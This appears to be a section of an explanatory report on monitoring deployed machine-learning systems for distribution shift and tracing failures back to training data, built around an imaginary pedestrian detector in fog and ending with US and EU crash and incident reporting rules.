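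Researchers also disagree about what these monitors should flag. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that some think a model should cope with changed conditions, so a monitor should flag only new kinds of object. The paper argues that some changed conditions make predictions unreliable, and that discarding those predictions is then safer. Until the company has a detector that works in fog, it needs the monitor to flag fog.

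A monitor can also predict mistakes directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to recognise images in which a standard detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning. It was set at a level meant to give 5% false alarms and tested on everyday photographs. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. With four alternative monitors, the detector found 65% to 69% of the people in the accepted images.

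The monitor was trained on everyday photographs, and its advantage was smaller on images unlike them. In bad weather, the detector found 71.4% of the people in images the monitor accepted, compared with 65% to 68% in images the alternatives accepted. Two of the alternatives did better than the monitor on sketches. A learned monitor can therefore have the same gaps as the model it checks, especially if engineers train both on the same data.

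A sequence of frames may reveal more than a single frame. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks the internal activity of lidar-based detectors over time, and reports that this monitor recognised failures better than an otherwise matched single-frame version.

### The population stability index

A drift monitor ignores individual images and looks at proportions. The company chooses a property, such as weather, divides it into bins, and records each bin's share of the development data. It then computes the same shares for each new batch. The population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit scores, combines the differences:

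PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

Here p_i is the share of bin i in the development data and q_i its share in use. The index is zero if the shares are identical and positive otherwise. For the imaginary detector:

| | Development data | In use | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.2% | 3% | 0.028 × ln(15) = 0.0758 |
| Clear air | 99.8% | 97% | −0.028 × ln(0.972) = 0.0008 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.077 |

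Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as no meaningful change, and many wait for 0.2 before raising an alarm. The company would therefore do nothing, although the detector's miss rate has risen from 1.06% to 1.87%, past the release limit of 1.5%. The detector exceeds that limit once fog reaches about 1.7% of images, when the index is only 0.033. The index would reach 0.2 only when fog made up 6% of images and the detector missed 2.7% of pedestrians.

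The index can also be high when the detector's performance has not changed. Suppose the share of overcast images rises from 50% to 80% and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians whether or not the sky is overcast. The index is 0.42, more than five times the score for fog, but the miss rate is still 1%.

If m_i is the miss rate in bin i, the harm from a change in proportions is:

change in miss rate = Σ (q_i − p_i) × m_i

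For fog, this gives 0.028 × (30% − 1%), or about 0.81 percentage points. The index leaves out m_i, so it can't distinguish a dangerous change from a harmless one. A company that has measured its miss rate in each condition should monitor this sum instead. Neither formula detects concept shift, because the mix of images stays the same when only the correct answers change.

The company also needs software to recognise fog in millions of untagged images. Suppose it trains that software on its own 2,000 foggy images, which all show thin mist, but half the fog on the road is dense. The software would classify images of dense fog as clear, and the index would fall from 0.077 to 0.026.

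### Comparing whole images

Weather is a single property with a few values, whereas an image contains millions of numbers. Developers usually pass each image through a network, keep a few hundred features, and compare those. There are three common approaches:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the old and new data.
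- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all the features together. It checks whether images within each set resemble one another more than they resemble images in the other set.
- A classifier test trains a model to tell old images from new ones. If its AUC on examples it has not seen stays near 0.5, it has found no difference.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, compared such tests on records of American adults. The experiment gradually raised people's recorded age by up to 5 or 20 years while the other 13 columns stayed the same. With 200 records a day, the results were:

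| Test | False-alarm days in 30 | Drift days with an alarm: 5 years / 20 years | Days until first alarm: 5 years / 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 1.6 | 40% / 84% | 5.2 / 2.6 |
| KS | 0.2 | 30% / 90% | 7.4 / 2.0 |
| Classifier test | 0.4 | 0% / 46% | none / 6.4 |
| MMD | 0 | 0% / 0% | none / none |

MMD's low number of false alarms is no advantage, because with its default settings it detected none of the age shifts. PSI depends heavily on batch size. With 50 records a day, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days, but with 300 or more the false alarms stopped. Chance alone produces an average PSI score of roughly (number of bins − 1) / (number of records), which for ten bins and 50 records is 0.18, close to the alarm level.

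Testing many properties also produces more false alarms. If the company ran 14 independent tests a day at the 5% significance level, it would get at least one false alarm on about half of days. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh reports that this greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without the correction, so the experiment is weak evidence that it works.

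In the aerial study, tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally worked better on larger batches, though one test was reliable even with 16. But every image in those batches came from the new source. If 3% of road images are foggy, a batch of 64 contains about two foggy ones, which are much harder to detect than a whole batch of new images. Larger batches also take longer to collect, and the study's timings don't include that delay.

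### Detecting harm instead of change

Some monitors look for disagreement between models. Models that fit the training data equally well tend to give the same answer where the data determine the answer and different answers elsewhere. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such monitor, D3M. It generates many plausible variants of a model's last layer and finds the variant that disagrees most with the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that disagreement is higher than on nearly all batches of familiar data.

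They compared it with seven other monitors on three shifts that all made the models less accurate. The table gives detection rates for four of the eight, with batches of 10 and 50 unlabelled cases and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Monitor | Heart patients at other hospitals: 10 / 50 | New photographs of familiar objects: 10 / 50 | Tissue from another hospital: 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
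| D3M (disagreement) | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron (disagreement) | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Classifier test | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| MMD with learned features | 9% / 27% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% |

The new photographs looked much like the old ones, but the model made more mistakes on them. With 50 of the new photographs, the two tests that only compare inputs raised alarms no more often than expected by chance, while the disagreement monitors usually raised alarms. However, D3M's results varied widely between runs, and Detectron needs the original training data and extra training during use, which would be awkward in a car or a hospital.

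D3M also raised fewer false alarms than the alternatives when a change in the data did little harm to a model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The model's performance barely fell in later years.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A company may want to know how accurate its model is now, as well as whether something has changed. The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the model's confidence over new, unlabelled cases. If the average is 0.9, a well-calibrated model should be right about 90% of the time. Because neural networks are usually overconfident, developers first rescale the confidence until its average matches the accuracy measured on labelled validation data.

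*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes another method, average thresholded confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy on new cases. If the model is right on 92% of validation cases, developers set the threshold at the confidence level that 92% of those cases exceed. The estimated accuracy is the share of new cases above that threshold.

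These methods assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which rules out concept shift, and that a given confidence level remains as trustworthy as before. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that the second assumption often fails because models become overconfident on shifted data, which makes the estimate too optimistic. It adds that, without such assumptions, a model's true accuracy generally can't be determined from unlabelled data and the model's outputs.

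Better calibration makes estimates of a model's performance more accurate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) rescale confidence separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced the error in estimated performance by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in outlining objects such as brain lesions.

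These methods would still fail for the pedestrian detector in fog. If the detector misses a faint pedestrian, it produces no confidence score to average. And if labellers overlooked faint pedestrians in the validation images too, calibration fits the estimate to incorrect labels.

### Tracking errors without being fooled by chance

Labels make most of these assumptions unnecessary, but someone has to supply the labels. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but the car company learns of a missed pedestrian only if there is a crash or a complaint, or if it pays people to check a random sample of images.

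Checking the results every day makes a false alarm more likely. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the company runs it once. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps testing as data arrive is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Their solution treats the test as a series of bets. The company starts with a stake of 1 and, for each checked pedestrian, multiplies it by:

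(probability of this result at the suspected miss rate) / (probability at the permitted miss rate)

If the detector stays within its limit, the stake does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the stake as often as it likes and raise an alarm if it reaches 20.

Suppose the permitted miss rate is 1.5% and the company suspects the true rate is 1.87%. Each miss multiplies the stake by 1.25 and each detection multiplies it by 0.996, so if the company is right, the alarm is raised after about 7,000 checked pedestrians on average. If the company tests fog separately and suspects a 10% miss rate there, each miss multiplies the stake by 6.7 and each detection by 0.91. With a true miss rate of 30% in fog, the alarm needs only about seven foggy pedestrians. If 3% of pedestrians are seen in fog, finding seven means checking roughly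 230 picked at random. The company can also divide its starting stake among several conditions and keep the same guarantee, though each alarm then takes longer.

Auditors usually need fewer labelled cases if they already know where the model is weak. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who knew the model's weak subject could reach a conclusion with 15 to 25 labelled cases, while auditors who had to find the weakness themselves usually needed more.

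*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs fewer human labels. Another model labels most of the new cases, and a few human labels correct for its mistakes. The monitor raises an alarm when even a deliberately low estimate of the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance.

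In one test, researchers gradually added noise to images and supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's error passed the tolerance at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a version using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the test. For a language model that began receiving questions it couldn't answer, the error passed the tolerance at step 280 and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The usual setting allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over a whole run, so a company that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

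Averaging results over the whole period since release also delays detection. If the pedestrian detector missed 1.06% of pedestrians for a year and then 1.87%, the average would take another 14 months to pass 1.5%. A company worried about sudden failures should also test recent periods separately.

### What to do after an alarm

If a single image triggers the alarm, the car has seconds to respond. It can hand control to the driver, who needs time to react and may not see any better in the fog. It can slow down, which is often the better choice because halving the speed cuts the braking distance by about three-quarters, and the detector gets a clearer view as the car approaches. Stopping protects pedestrians ahead but could cause a collision from behind on a motorway.

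When drift monitors or error tracking raise an alarm, the company usually has time to investigate. It can exclude fog from the operating conditions while it labels recent images and finds out what changed. It might then choose a different threshold for fog, as Taylor and colleagues did, or retrain the detector and run the new version alongside the old one without letting the new version control the car.

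The alarm threshold should depend on the response. Suppose a monitor judges 10,000 one-minute stretches of driving, of which 300 are foggy:

| Setting | Correct alarms | Missed foggy stretches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90% of fog, flags 5% of clear air | 270 | 30 | 485 |
| Strict: catches 60% of fog, flags 0.5% of clear air | 180 | 120 | about 49 |

The sensitive setting is better if a missed alarm does more than about five times the harm of a false one. That ratio is plausible if an alarm only slows the car, but less so if it stops the car in traffic. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because drivers learn to ignore them and engineers switch the monitor off.

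### Practical problems that remain unsolved

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects problems from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It deals mainly with generative AI and records what practitioners find difficult, but does not measure how often monitors fail.

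Many of the difficulties concern what to compare a system with. Labels from real use often cost too much, arrive late or never arrive. Participants also wanted to know how to set a performance baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. The pedestrian-detection company can use its own test results as a baseline. A hospital that buys a model may not have such results, and the maker may not see how the hospital uses the model.

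Participants disagreed more about how to organise monitoring than about whether it was needed. They asked how often to check, who should do the checking and who should fix any problems found. Detailed logs can expose private information, and human review is expensive. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The company in the pedestrian example could settle that before release by writing down which alarm switches the system off in fog and who has the authority to switch it back on.

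## Tracing failures in use back to the training data

A drift alarm or a series of missed pedestrians tells the company that something is wrong, but not whether the training data caused it. To find out, engineers can work backwards from the failures. For the imaginary pedestrian detector, with invented results, the audit might go like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect failures | People check a random sample of 20,000 pedestrians filmed in use | The detector missed 374 |
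| 2. Group them by condition | Compare the misses with the number of pedestrians in each condition | Dense fog: 150 of 300 missed. Thin fog: 30 of 300. Clear air: 194 of 19,400 |
| 3. Count matching training examples | Sort the 2,000 foggy training images by density | 60 show dense fog |
| 4. Inspect their labels | Search those 60 images again, each of which shows one pedestrian | Labellers overlooked 36 people |
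| 5. Form a causal hypothesis | List the explanations that fit | Too few images of dense fog, missing labels, or both |
| 6. Retrain | Change the data and nothing else | Several new detectors |
| 7. Compare on fresh cases | Test each detector on 1,000 newly filmed pedestrians in dense fog | A miss rate for each |

Before step 1, the engineers have to decide which uses count and how to measure failure. Two audits of the same data can reach opposite conclusions if the auditors haven't agreed on a measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were equally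 well calibrated across groups.

### Why the audit needs retraining

After step 5, the company has only a correlation. Dense fog is rare in its training data, but it also hides people, so the detector might do no better after training on thousands of such images. Only retraining on different, obtainable data can test directly whether this is a training-data failure. Suppose the company gets these results:

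| Training data | Pedestrians missed in dense fog |
|---|---|
| Original data | 50% |
| Original data with the 36 missing labels added | 48% |
| Original data plus 3,000 clear images from new roads | 46% |
| Original data plus 3,000 dense-fog images from the same new roads | 22% |

The company trains three copies of each version with different random seeds, and copies of the same version differ by up to three points. The missing labels therefore explain little of the failure, if any. The clear images serve as a control for the effect of the new roads alone. Without them, the company could overestimate how much training on fog helps. In the ACDC experiments, training on rainy images produced most of the gain in fog. Here the dense-fog images cut the miss rate by a further 24 points, so most of the failure comes from the training data. Some of the remaining misses may be people who are not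 visible in the image at all.

The company needs fresh cases because it chose the original 150 from the detector's failures. Detectors trained on identical data give different results for borderline pedestrians, so any new copy will probably detect some of those 150 people even if it is no better overall. The company also has to compare false alarms, since a new detector could miss fewer people simply by reporting more objects of every kind.

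This experiment is affordable for a detector. If one training run takes eight graphics processors two days, the twelve runs take 4,608 processor-hours, or about $9,200 at $2 an hour. Filming 3,000 pedestrians in dense fog would probably cost more. Retraining a large language model is much harder to justify. Meta reported using 30.84 million processor-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. At the same hourly price, that single run would cost about $62 million.

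Another obstacle is that companies have to correct faults quickly after release, which is why Vadlamani and colleagues consider full retraining impractical at that stage. Developers can instead retrain a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, as Anthropic did when it fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different safety data. These experiments provide good evidence about the data they change, but they can't rule out a cause in the pretraining data they leave unchanged.

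### Estimating the influence of each example

Data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to an output, without retraining the model once for each example. The classic method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017) adapted from statistics for use with neural networks. If z is one of N training examples and t is the case that went wrong, removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

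(1/N) × g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z and g_t are gradients, which show how the losses on z and t respond to a small change in each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. A positive result means z reduced the model's error on t, so removing z would increase that error. A negative result means z made the error worse. A foggy image with an unlabeled pedestrian might get a strongly negative score, because it trained the detector to treat a faint person as empty road.

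H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with 10 million parameters would need 100 trillion entries. Newer methods avoid computing it in full. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used an approximation that let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published the same year, compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and averages the results over several trained models.

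To measure a method's accuracy, researchers train many models on random parts of the data, often half each. For each model, they add up the scores of the examples in its training set and use the total to predict the model's output on t. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is called the linear datamodeling score. A value of 1 means the method ranks the outputs perfectly, and a value near 0 means it barely predicts their ranking. Training so many models is impractical for the largest models, where developers most need a substitute for retraining.

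Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) found that earlier methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of real retraining. Their method, MAGIC, follows each example's effect through the entire training run. It scored nearly perfectly in tests that included fine-tuning a language model with about two billion parameters. But explaining each output requires a calculation at least as long as the training run, so the method suits a few serious failures better than thousands of small ones.

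Chang and colleagues (2024) worked at a larger scale, tracing the answers of an eight-billion-parameter model to a collection of more than 160 billion tokens. Their attribution method was better than keyword search at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer, but worse at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. An auditor who searches only for text about a failure could therefore overlook the text that caused it. The experiments on subliminal learning support the same conclusion.

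Adding up scores for single examples can also give a misleading estimate of a group's effect. If the data contain 100 near-copies of one bad image, removing any one of them changes little, but removing all 100 may change a lot. GUDA (Murata et al., 2026) estimates a whole group's effect on an image generator by making the trained model unlearn that group.

Attribution methods can rank only the images that the company collected, so they can't show that the training set should have had 3,000 images of dense fog instead of 60. The company could film a few new scenes and estimate the effect of adding them, which would help it decide what to change before paying for retraining.

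### Failures that never reach the records

The example began with a random sample of pedestrians, but real investigations usually begin with crash reports, complaints or telemetry (data that cars send to their maker), each of which misses some failures.

In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal described gaps in Tesla's data (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla's safety statistics count a crash as involving FSD only if FSD was on at impact or within the five seconds before it. If FSD loses track of the car ahead and the driver takes control six seconds before the collision, Tesla does not count the crash. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses a 30-second window, so this gap affects Tesla's public claims more than the regulator's records.

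Lost telemetry could affect both. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, and the senators write that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The most serious failures are then the most likely to be missing from the data.

Suppose the imaginary company's cars hit 200 pedestrians, 60 of them in fog. Collisions in fog happen at higher speed because the car brakes late, so 40% of them destroy the transmitter, compared with 10% of the others. The company's records then show 36 collisions in fog and 126 in other conditions. Fog accounts for 22% of the recorded collisions, though it accounted for 30% of all collisions.

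The company still can't use those counts to compare collision rates in fog and elsewhere without knowing how far its cars drove in fog. If 3% of the miles were foggy, the recorded collisions are about nine times as frequent per mile in fog as elsewhere. (The true figure is about fourteen times.) If 22% of the miles were foggy, the recorded rate is the same in fog as elsewhere.

Late crash reports can also make failures harder to trace. NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla to explain why it had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. According to the agency, Tesla had recognised that some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended. NHTSA also asked about possible faults in the cars' communication modules, and about how Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry doesn't confirm.

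Complaints can fill some of these gaps, but they over-represent failures that people notice. An owner will notice if a car brakes for a shadow, but may never learn that it failed to detect a pedestrian if the owner braked first.

### American reporting rules

NHTSA says the current version of its crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025. For driver-assistance systems such as FSD, a company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Makers of self-driving cars must also report crashes in which a vehicle was towed away within five days, and many lesser crashes monthly. A complaint, a lawsuit or a news story counts as learning of a crash, so a company can't wait for its telemetry.

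In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to continue the order for three years with the reporting requirements unchanged (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). It turned down requests to add fleet mileage, near-misses and more detail about operating conditions. NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of crashes that deserve investigation, and it can demand mileage once it has opened a case.

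That approach works for a single alarming crash but less well for a gap in training data, which may show up only as a slightly higher crash rate in one kind of weather. Data on near-misses would help because the same gap should cause many more near-misses than crashes. Three weeks after NHTSA published its decision, the senators asked it to collect data on mileage, operating conditions and incidents without a crash. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and may then hear these arguments again.

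Medical device makers must tell the FDA within 30 days if they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. A model that misses a disease because of its training data has not obviously malfunctioned, and the doctor may not notice the miss. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect changes in patients and data over time, but the request created no new duties for makers.

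### European duties after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for that plan. The 2026 amendment replaces it with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility.

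Article 73 covers serious incidents. The deadlines on the European Commission's *Article 73* page run from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

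The provider can file an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule matters for data audits because a company that retrains its model and overwrites the old one destroys the version that failed, which is the baseline for step 7.

In September 2025, the European Commission put draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents out for comment, along with a reporting template (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Authorities can order measures, including a recall, within seven days of a report (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

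The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026, a date the 2026 amendment did not postpone. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. On a plain reading, the duties have little practical effect until then.

Several groups of products will stay outside even after those dates:

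- **Older systems.** The exemption for models already on sale generally covers the monitoring and reporting duties as well as the data requirements.
- **Cars.** Neither article applies directly to them, so a missed pedestrian in fog falls under vehicle law.
- **Medical devices.** Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law. A missed cancer falls under the reporting rules for medical devices.

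Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems either. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

### Who can examine the data, and for how long

The company's staff can carry out all seven steps. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulators and hired auditors typically get partial access, while outside researchers and users can only test what a system does. Outsiders can therefore collect and group failures, but can't count the training examples, inspect the labels or retrain the model.

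Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, market surveillance authorities can get full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. American regulators have to ask for such data case by case, as NHTSA did in Request 15 of its Tesla inquiry.

Access to training data helps only if the data still exist. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation, including a description of where the data came from and how they were labelled, for ten years after a system goes on the market. Providers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't say how long they must keep the datasets themselves. American vehicle makers must keep records of possible safety malfunctions for ten years, but that rule doesn't mention training data.

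The 2026 amendment partly fills the gap. The AI Office can now order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to check compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. It does not cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An order also can't recover data that a company has already deleted.

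The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives injured people a new way to obtain evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

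If a car hits someone in fog, relevant evidence could include how many of the car's training images showed fog. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, so it is unclear how courts will treat a dataset that the maker deleted before anyone made a claim.

Published reports rarely reveal the cause. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its reported crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA limits what companies can claim as confidential, but federal law prevents it from releasing protected information. Even an unredacted report would come too soon to identify a data fault, since nobody can audit the data in five days. Recall notices come later, but Waymo's notice left the cause blank. European incident reports go to the authorities, and the AI Act does not require them to be published. The AI Office must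 publish decisions that find a breach or make a company's commitments binding, but it must protect confidential information.

### Secrecy, privacy and burden

Crash reporting takes little work. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the whole industry, about 110 companies, spends 19,208 hours a year on them, which ten full-time employees could cover. Reporting mileage by weather would take more work, because cars would have to record the weather on every trip, including those without a crash.

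Storage is also cheap for many datasets. A million one-megabyte images take up one terabyte and 500 billion tokens of text take up about two, so either would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Raw video from millions of cars would take far more space, but a company could keep only the clips it used for training.

Privacy is a better reason to delete data. Street footage shows faces and number plates, and hospital records are even more sensitive. European law generally lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The rules are stricter for sensitive data used to correct bias, which the provider must delete once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A hospital might later find that the model still fails one ethnic group, after the records that could explain the failure have been deleted. Keeping counts and sources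 would allow step 3 of the audit, but steps 4 and 6 need the examples themselves. Encrypted storage that the company may open only after a serious failure would be a reasonable compromise, if the law accepts safety investigation as a purpose.

Makers, including Tesla, also argue that disclosure helps competitors. Confidentiality rules and published summary figures can address much of this concern, as they can for audits before release, but rivals would still learn where a product is weak.

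If the company uses the retraining test to show that 3,000 more images would have prevented most of its misses in dense fog, it also produces evidence for anyone who sues it. Its lawyers may therefore advise against running the test. The directive's presumptions give the company a reason to run it, because a maker that can't explain a failure may find it harder to rebut a presumed defect. But the presumptions apply only in court, after someone has been hurt and has sued.
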